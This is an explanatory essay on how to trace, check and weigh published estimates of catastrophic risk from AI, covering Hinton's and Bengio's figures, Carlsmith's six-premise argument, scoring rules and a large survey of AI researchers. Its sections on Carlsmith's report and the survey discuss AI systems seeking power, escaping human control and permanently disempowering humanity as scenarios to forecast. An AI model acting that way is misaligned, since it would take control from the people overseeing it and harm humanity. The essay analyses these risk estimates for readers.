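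Hinton has given the figure of 10–20% so often that it has no single original source, and the event it refers to varies. In 2025 he gave it as the chance of AI taking over and called it a wild guess, Fortune reported. At a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". In August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", Scribner reports. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

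The caveat is Hinton's only account of how he reached the figure, so a retelling without it leaves the sixth item blank, and readers can imagine that the figure came from a model. The introduction to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years. The thirty years probably come from news reports of a BBC radio interview in December 2024. The introduction omits the caveat, though the article goes on to include answers from five experts, three of whom say that AI is not an existential risk.

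Quoting only the caveat would also mislead, because Hinton thinks the danger is serious enough to keep repeating the number. Confirming that he said it doesn't show how much the number can support.

If Anyone Builds It's campaign page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton as putting the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", and the mid-2025 copy of Wikipedia's table has the same figure. Both go back to a question-and-answer session at METR in June 2024. Hinton gave two figures in that session. His own impression was more than 50%, and he arrived at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of other people who worry less. The campaign page does say that he was speaking of his personal estimates, but a reader who sees 10–20% in one place and more than 50% in another will probably conclude that he changed his mind.

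### Numbers that somebody else put together

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told an Australian radio programme in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" (ABC News, *AI's dark in-joke*, 2023). He based this on a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, a chance of more than 50% that AI or humans then turn the technology against humanity at scale, and a "maybe 50 per cent" chance of holding off such attacks.

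The mid-2025 copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* page lists Bengio at 50%. Its note quotes the first two inputs to his estimate but omits the third and the result, 20%. Whoever made the entry apparently mistook an input for the result, although the cited article includes the 20% figure. Wikipedia's editors have since corrected the table, but copies of the old version remain online.

In this case a speaker really did calculate. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a formula for it:

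risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The ABC inputs fit if PA is the chance that human-level AI arrives, PB and PC are the chances that humans or the AI itself turn it against humanity, and PD is the chance that the defences hold. If PB and PC are each 55%, the middle part, which is the chance that at least one of the two attacks happens, is about 80%. With PA and PD at 50%, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 gives 20%. The 55% figures are a reconstruction, chosen because they produce Bengio's answer. Anyone can check the multiplication, but all four inputs are opinions, which Bengio suggests taking from a poll of experts and averaging.

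Other entries in the same table started as verbal statements, so a trace of one should end with the original wording. The table lists Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, at more than 50%, citing a 2016 CNN article that quotes him as saying AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". He gave no percentage there. An editor seems to have reasoned that "most likely" means more than half, which is a fair reading of the phrase but not a forecast by Altman. Later lists, including Shendruk's, have him at more than 0%. The table puts the AI researcher Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%, and its note explains only that he considers such a disaster less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

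### One in six, and one in a thousand

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. That figure covers all causes, from asteroids to engineered diseases. He put the chance from unaligned AI alone at one in ten. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a permanent tyranny. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

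Wikipedia's table cites a 2023 ABC News article for Ord's 10%. The article's headline is a question about whether there is really "a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century". It narrows the event to extinction without changing the number, so it overstates, by an unknown amount, what Ord said about extinction. In another case, a reader of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten quoted one of its posts as saying that Ord "estimated a 16% total chance of extinction by 2020". The reader looked up the reference, found a book from March 2020, and asked whether Ord had expected humanity to die out in the next nine months. The year was presumably a misprint for 2120, and a misprint of 2050 would have been much harder to spot.

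The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, started a chain of quotation with a figure that was an assumption, not an estimate. Stern had to decide how much less to count people's welfare merely because they will live later. He thought the only good reason to count it less was that those people may never exist. He therefore included a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction in the model's discount rate, without basing the figure on any study of asteroids or pandemics. Over a century this comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which the review itself said seemed high.

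In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit, wrote in its annual report on catastrophic risks that the Stern Review had suggested a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The report added that, if this was correct, a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. *The Atlantic* based a story on the comparison. After the foundation sent a correction, the magazine changed the text and told readers that it had presented a modelling assumption as a vetted scholarly estimate.

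The foundation was honest to write "if", but readers still had no way of knowing that "estimate" was the wrong word. Checking the number against the Stern Review would not have helped, since 0.1% is there. Readers could have found the mistake only by asking how Stern reached that figure.

### How common such errors are

For decades, medical researchers have estimated how often journal articles cite sources that don't support their claims, which hand-picked cases like these cannot show. They draw samples of citations, look up each source and judge whether it supports the claim. Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled 28 such studies in 2015 and found errors in about 25% of quotations, and serious errors in about 12%. In a 2025 update covering 46 studies and some 32,000 quotations, they found errors in 16.9% and serious errors in 8%, with no clear improvement over the years.

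If that rate held at each step and the errors were independent, a claim cited three times in succession would have a 43% chance of picking up at least one error, and a 22% chance of a serious one. Neither condition necessarily holds for AI figures. Journalists on deadline may do worse than medical authors, but a short post that anyone can open is easier to quote correctly than a clinical trial. Still, the medical studies show that careful, trained authors with the source in front of them misreport it often enough to make checking worthwhile.

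More people now read a chatbot's summary instead of the source. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models tended to state results more broadly than the originals did, for instance by turning a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. For three of the models this happened in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people, and asking the models for accuracy did not help. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. This kind of error is still worth checking for, because summaries tend to drop limits such as "in her view" and "within ten years". A chatbot is useful for finding the original,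 but the six items should come from the original.

### When to stop, and when to drop the figure

A writer can stop tracing a figure after reaching the speaker's own words and filling in each of the six items, even if some entries are "not stated". Gaps are no reason to discard a figure. "Hubinger, who gave no method, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%" is a complete and accurate report. If the recording is unavailable, the writer can name the outlet that quoted it and let the reader judge how reliable that is. When a speaker has given several figures, it is usually best to report the latest, with its date, unless the speaker has explained the difference, as Hinton did.

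A writer should drop a figure if its citations lead in a circle, as when a list cites an encyclopedia entry that cites another list. A percentage that an editor made out of a phrase should also go, though the phrase itself may be worth quoting. So should a figure used for an event that the speaker never mentioned. Amodei's 25%, for example, doesn't belong in an article about extinction, however well sourced it is. If an hour's search turns up no original, leaving the number out will seldom make the article worse.

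A writer who has already published a wrong version can do what *The Atlantic* did and say in the correction what kind of number the figure was. Silently replacing 2030 with 2036 would fix the page but not the copies other people have made of it.

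## Judging what one expert's probability can support

Tracing Hubinger's "more than 10%" back to his post shows who said it and which event he meant, but not how much weight the figure deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think probabilities of extinction by AI deserve very little weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start by imagining that they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Everyone would ask for their evidence, but they think people have stopped asking when the subject is AI.

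### Past cases, models and feel

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a model, or the forecaster's own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a set that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which an insurer can accept. Choosing one for a political event is harder. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any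 of these whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

A good model can make up for missing cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. The closest real example is the model of asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the rate of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a model like this for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that is much shakier than any assumption in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

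That leaves the forecaster's feel for the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A feeling isn't necessarily worthless, because it can draw on past cases and half-formed models that the forecaster can't put into words. But to accept the number, a sceptic has to trust the forecaster, and the usual reason to do that is a good track record.

### How to score a forecaster

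A scoring rule is a formula that rates a forecaster's probabilities against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero or negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

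| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happens | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 80% | does not happen | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | happens | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 1% | does not happen | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| one in a million | happens | 1.00 | −13.82 |
| one in a million | does not happen | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The logarithmic and Brier scoring rules are both "proper": forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But under both rules, the penalty for overestimating a tiny risk is usually very small. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and one forecaster gives it 1% while another gives the true chance. Each time the event doesn't happen, which is almost always, the second forecaster scores better by only about 0.01 points under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule.

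Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything people ask them about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true figure. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower, so F is the better forecaster. For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule.

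The numbers are so large because F's lead is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which is one event in a hundred. On those events, F's average lead is of the order of ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the lead is of the order of ε² and ε³, or 0.0001 and 0.000001 of a point. Even a perfect forecaster's score on a single event varies by about 0.3 of a point, since events with a 30% chance sometimes happen. Averaging over N events reduces this noise to √(0.1/N). The noise has to be well below F's lead for us to detect the lead, which takes roughly 1/ε⁴ events under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.

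Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That is too strong, because their calculation has F and G forecast different sets of events, so luck in one set doesn't cancel out luck in the other. If both forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and the noise from those events drops out of the comparison. F then needs only about 100,000 events under either rule, about 1,000 of which have true chances below 1%.

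A reader could also check only the events to which G gave 1%, instead of the overall score. If none of 300 such events happens, G's 1% figures are probably too high, because true chances of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

Forecasting three hundred long shots is practical, but the result would apply to AI extinction only if the long shots resembled it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because skill with elections has no obvious connection to aliens. This objection is the more serious one, and it applies however many forecasts it takes to catch G.

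Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has a reason to estimate high. More exactly, as their footnote explains, a proper scoring rule rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. If someone finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 2.9% equally plausible, the mean is about 1%, while the median is 0.1%. The 1% is that person's credence, even if it looks inflated, because they should consider a bet at those odds fair.

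### Reasons to state a number anyway

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities to events that can happen only once against the objection that such a figure implies knowledge the speaker doesn't have. Alexander compares three coins. One is fair, one is biased in an unknown direction, and the third may be some other process with two outcomes that somebody has labelled heads and tails. The right probability of heads is 50% each time, although we know a lot about the first coin and almost nothing about the third. A probability describes how likely each outcome is but not how much evidence lies behind the estimate, so anyone who wants to know that has to ask.

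Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who guessed. If somebody insists that these aren't real probabilities, Alexander will call them "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about the principle, but they object to the AI figures because nobody has justified them.

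A set of credences is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, for example by giving extinction and survival chances that add up to 100%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts that credences about single events can be coherent, but argues that this is a very weak requirement, which a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% both meet. The essay contrasts such credences with a figure from John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If Graunt had doubled his figure, people could have found the error by checking the records, but no such records exist for checking a p(doom) of 30%.

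Cosmos Institute seems too harsh in concluding that a claim which can't be wrong about the world tells us nothing about it. An experienced mechanic's hunch that a car won't last the winter is worth having even if nobody tracks how often the mechanic is right, though the mechanic has at least seen other cars break down.

Leaving the number out also doesn't remove the guess. Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody has made an explicit forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast without a figure when they write in their essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts of this risk are so unreliable, and they promised to argue the point in a later essay.

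Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, answers Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be for policy. One use is to expose disagreement, as Kent found when he asked his colleagues for their odds. Forecasters expose more of the disagreement when they give a separate number for each step of an argument.

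### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. It asks how likely it is that AI systems will seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six hold is then their product:

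0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith briefly explains each factor. The third premise is that it will be hard to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways. He expects the objectives of such systems to be difficult to control, but he also expects testing to reveal many of the problems and thinks fear of liability and public anger would deter companies, so he gives the premise a 40% chance. He gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, mainly because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before anything does a trillion dollars of damage.

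Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and fill in the same six numbers. The table includes answers from two of these reviewers, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The company Good Judgment also recruited a group of superforecasters, people with proven records on short-term questions, and the table includes their combined answers. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the superforecasters' results.

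| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
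| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

Garfinkel's total is about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's. Garfinkel gives lower probabilities for five of the six premises, but most of the gap comes from doubts that such AI will arrive by 2070 and that safe versions will be so much harder to build. The superforecasters give the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith does, and the last three much lower ones. They give the sixth 40%, while he gives it 95%. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, because people can agree on what would happen and still disagree about whether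 a future under AI control would be a catastrophe. Readers could not learn where the two forecasts differ from the totals alone, which are 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters.

In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reports assigning his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had set the fourth premise too low. The two men's estimates are close, but this is less reassuring than agreement between two physical measurements would be, because both estimates come from people in the same small field. Shah also calls the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

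Carlsmith warns that the number of premises can affect the product. People hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. If someone never goes above 90%, the product can't exceed about 53% for six premises or 28% for twelve, whatever the evidence. People may also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo raised it in his review, and his overall figure is well above the product of his premise probabilities. The superforecasters' overall figure is five times their product, though some of that gap may arise because the medians for six premises need not multiply to the median overall figure.

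As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts that this helps much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also notes that a shorter argument can hide how many separate things must go wrong. Multiplying the six probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that happen without all six premises being true, for which he would add a percentage point or two.

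He acknowledges that his estimate is unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and he expects that to influence his thinking. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say in the note which premises had changed, so the newer figure is harder to inspect than the one it replaced.

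### When the argument itself is wrong

Somebody can choose every number in an argument with care and still have overlooked a flaw in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A risk report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The chance that a reader wants is

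P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

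Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They recommend asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate and whether the calculation is correct. Carlsmith's calculation is easy to check because it is only multiplication. The doubt is about the theory that capable AI systems with all sorts of goals would find power useful, and about whether six steps are a good model of what would follow.

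The correction matters most for very confident estimates. Another of the report's reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.00002%, or roughly one in five million. A reader who sees a 1% chance that this reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, gets about 0.01%, 500 times Thorstad's figure. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's 99.9% rests on a mistake, and a 50% chance of survival if it does, humanity's chance of survival rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

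Ord and colleagues expect the correction for possible flaws in an argument to be negligible for estimates near 10%, but they have well-tested scientific arguments in mind. A reader might reasonably think there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument has a serious flaw. If the risk given such a flaw is 1%, his 5% estimate becomes 3.8%. If it is 20%, because the danger comes from somewhere he didn't look, the estimate becomes 9.5%.

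Those inputs are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who allows for this must end up with a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. They are right, but a guess is enough to show that nobody should believe a one-in-five-million estimate unless the argument behind it is extraordinarily reliable. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also makes it more credible, since both arguments would have to be flawed for it to be wrong.

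### The quarrel over p(doom)

Most people who state a p(doom) give no premises. According to Cosmos Institute, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in clear reasoning. Some people who worry a lot about AI now want to drop the term. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, writes that it can mean, among other things, that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after somebody builds AGI, or shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. People who disagree about one of these may disagree about how fast AI will improve or how hard it is to control, and the number doesn't show which. King also thinks that a high p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, and that explicit probabilities put off people who aren't used to them.

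A comment under King's post describes an imaginary conversation in which one person misreads another's p(doom). Alice says hers is 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control of their future but not their lives. Bob, who takes "doom" to mean extinction, answers 5% and says that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he sees little danger of losing control. But Bob thinks that loss is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Both expect humans to lose control, and they disagree about whether that is acceptable. Someone comparing only their numbers could think they disagree about what will happen instead.

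The choice of event also matters when the estimates come from a single team. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses one model for several kinds of disaster. It estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 6% through loss of control and about 12% through AGI in any way. Either number could appear in a list as the team's p(doom). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* says that the term leaves out what people do about the risk, which makes the probability sound like a constant of nature even though good regulation might lower it a lot.

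*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes much of this and recommends against spreading the term, but argues that even a rough answer shows where a speaker stands. If an employee of an AI company says 80%, the conversation can move straight to what that person should be doing about the risk. If the employee says less than 1%, they probably haven't encountered the arguments, and the conversation can start there. In both cases the number leads people to ask why, which is more useful than asking for the number itself.

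A listener can learn something from a gap as wide as the one between 1% and 80%, even if neither speaker could defend their exact number. But Bob's 5% would mislead the listener about his view, so the question has to name the event. Inferring ignorance from a low answer is also risky, because Garfinkel and Thorstad both gave probabilities below 1% after reviewing Carlsmith's whole argument in writing.

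### A bare figure and a figure with reasons

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a bare figure, but it specifies an event and a period. It can show that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company takes extinction within a decade seriously and would reject an estimate of 0.1%. It can't show that the risk is above 10%, or that Hubinger is more accurate than a colleague who says 1%. He knows the systems closely through his job, but he probably also works with many people who share his worries. His post doesn't help a reader decide how much to adjust for either.

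Carlsmith's 5% is still a judgement, but readers can dispute it premise by premise. Someone who thinks the progress METR has recorded makes the first premise nearly certain can raise its probability from 65% to 95%, which brings the overall estimate to 7.5%. Someone who trusts testing to catch most power-seeking can halve the probability of the third premise, which lowers the original estimate to 2.6%. If new evidence appears on either point, readers will also know which number to change.

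Astral Codex Ten compares quoting Bengio's 20% probability to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Such a statement directs the listener to people who have arguments, though it isn't an argument itself. Readers can find Bengio's arguments in his writing. When someone has published no reasons for their probability, a writer shouldn't use it in a calculation.

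## Reading a survey of AI researchers

A survey gathers many such bare figures at once. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. That result is about policy, and for researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction, writers still rely on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose latest published answers date from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran another round in 2024. Its results had still not appeared in March 2026, so the person who had set up a bet on the outcome, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed the deadline. *Large language models put existential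 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, compares AI models with human researchers and still uses the 2023 answers for the humans.

"AI researchers now think" is a poor way to introduce these numbers, because the respondents gave them almost a year and a half before METR's longest time horizon reached one hour. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have moved since then, but combining the old survey with the new one would be risky because they asked different questions.

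### How the survey works

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds of their survey. For the 2023 round, they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 addresses failed. They got 2,778 replies, or 15% of the people they could reach. In 2022, they wrote to a random half of the people who had published at two of the conferences, and 738 replied, or 17%.

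Before the main mailing in 2023, the team offered one small group $50 for taking part and another group nothing. The paid group replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who were already worried about extinction.

To cover many topics without a very long questionnaire, the team gave each respondent a random selection of questions. Nearly everyone got a general question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines will exist and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 they also got one of three questions that began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction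 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows how the questions differed and what people answered.

| Question | Distinctive wording | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances | "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
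| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 162 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within a century | as for AI advances, plus "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can make the median jump. On the AI-advances question, if about 40 of the 1,321 respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled.

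This helps explain an oddity in the table. The loss-of-control question should get the lower probability, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The shares who gave 10% or more are much closer, at 51% and 47%, and chance alone could produce that gap.

Grace and colleagues say in one place that these shares of people gave "at least" 10% and in another that they gave "greater than" 10%. Only "at least" can be right for the loss-of-control question, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would be above 10% too. IFLScience copied "greater than" in its news story.

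### How "half of researchers" lost its details

In early 2023 a claim spread that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, made it famous in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. The claim comes from the loss-of-control question in the 2022 survey, which had a median of 10%. About half of the 162 conference authors who answered this question gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The popular claim differs from this result in three ways.

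The first change is from "respondents" to "researchers". The team chose at random who would get the question, so the 162 answers are a fair guide to the views of all 738 respondents, give or take about eight percentage points. Applying the result to everyone invited assumes that people who didn't reply hold similar views. Applying it to "AI researchers" also assumes that two conferences represent the whole field. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that even the wider 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

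The second change is from "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that it was a small part, since several people wrote comments about other disasters, and she warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary. AI Impacts used the short phrase "human extinction or similar" when it announced the 2023 results.

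The third change turns "at least 10%" into a belief that the thing will happen. Someone who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't. A 2022 survey of language-technology researchers was misread in a similar way. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Improve the News' *Survey* reported in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" one. People can find an event plausible without fearing it much, and the respondents had given no probability.

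The claim held up fairly well in 2023, when four times as many people answered the loss-of-control question and 51% of them put the probability at 10% or more. But that was the highest of four results, and the figure for the general question was 38%, down from 48% a year earlier. "Between two-fifths and half of respondents, depending on the question" would be a fair summary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build such systems, uses the lowest figure, 38%. It attributes the figure to survey respondents, quotes the outcome as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and keeps the condition that AI first outperforms humans at everything. However, the same passage opens by claiming a "broad consensus" about the threat, and 38% of respondents is too few to establish one.

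### A mistaken correction

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who spoke to Scientific American), fact-checked the claim in April 2023. She pointed out how few people had answered the question behind it, which was a fair objection to the phrase "half of AI researchers".

Other critics went further and said that the survey had a response rate of four percent. They seem to have divided the 162 answers to the question by the roughly 4,300 people invited. But most of the other respondents were randomly assigned different questions and never saw this one, so their missing answers weren't refusals. Random assignment makes the result less precise, since fewer people answer each question, but it doesn't bias the result towards worried people or calm ones.

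The response rate in 2022 was 17%. A weaker objection does hold for that year, because only 536 of the 738 respondents finished the survey, and counting only them lowers the rate to about 12%. AI Impacts answers the charge that people dropped out by citing the 95% who finished in 2023, which doesn't support the 2022 result. The better defence is that the larger 2023 survey, which hardly anyone dropped out of, gave nearly the same answer to the same question.

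### The people who didn't reply

AI Impacts got responses from 15% of the people it could reach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to respond because many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many researchers declined for the same reason, the published medians would be too high.

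Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed how to put a size on this problem in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results. Suppose that 40% of respondents gave 10% or more, and that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If o is the share among respondents and r is how many times likelier the worried are to reply, the true share is

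s = o / (o + r × (1 − o))

With o at 40% and r at 3, s is about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. In the original thread under the AI Impacts post, he called a threefold difference implausibly large. For a true share of 5% to look like 40%, worried researchers would have to be almost 13 times as likely to reply as the others. So this bias could halve the result, but it would have to be enormous to bring the true share close to zero.

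Grace's replies in the FAQ suggest that the bias is smaller than threefold. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and extinction was not mentioned until the third page. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could belong to the AI safety community. Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among people who had given those impacts little or no thought, and who had no obvious reason to take part out of worry.

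That argument defends the survey against bias but somewhat weakens it as evidence about AI. If people who have hardly considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may mean little more than "unlikely, but worth mentioning". A trader on Manifold, apparently a bot, explains the steady 5% this way, as a placeholder that people fall back on.

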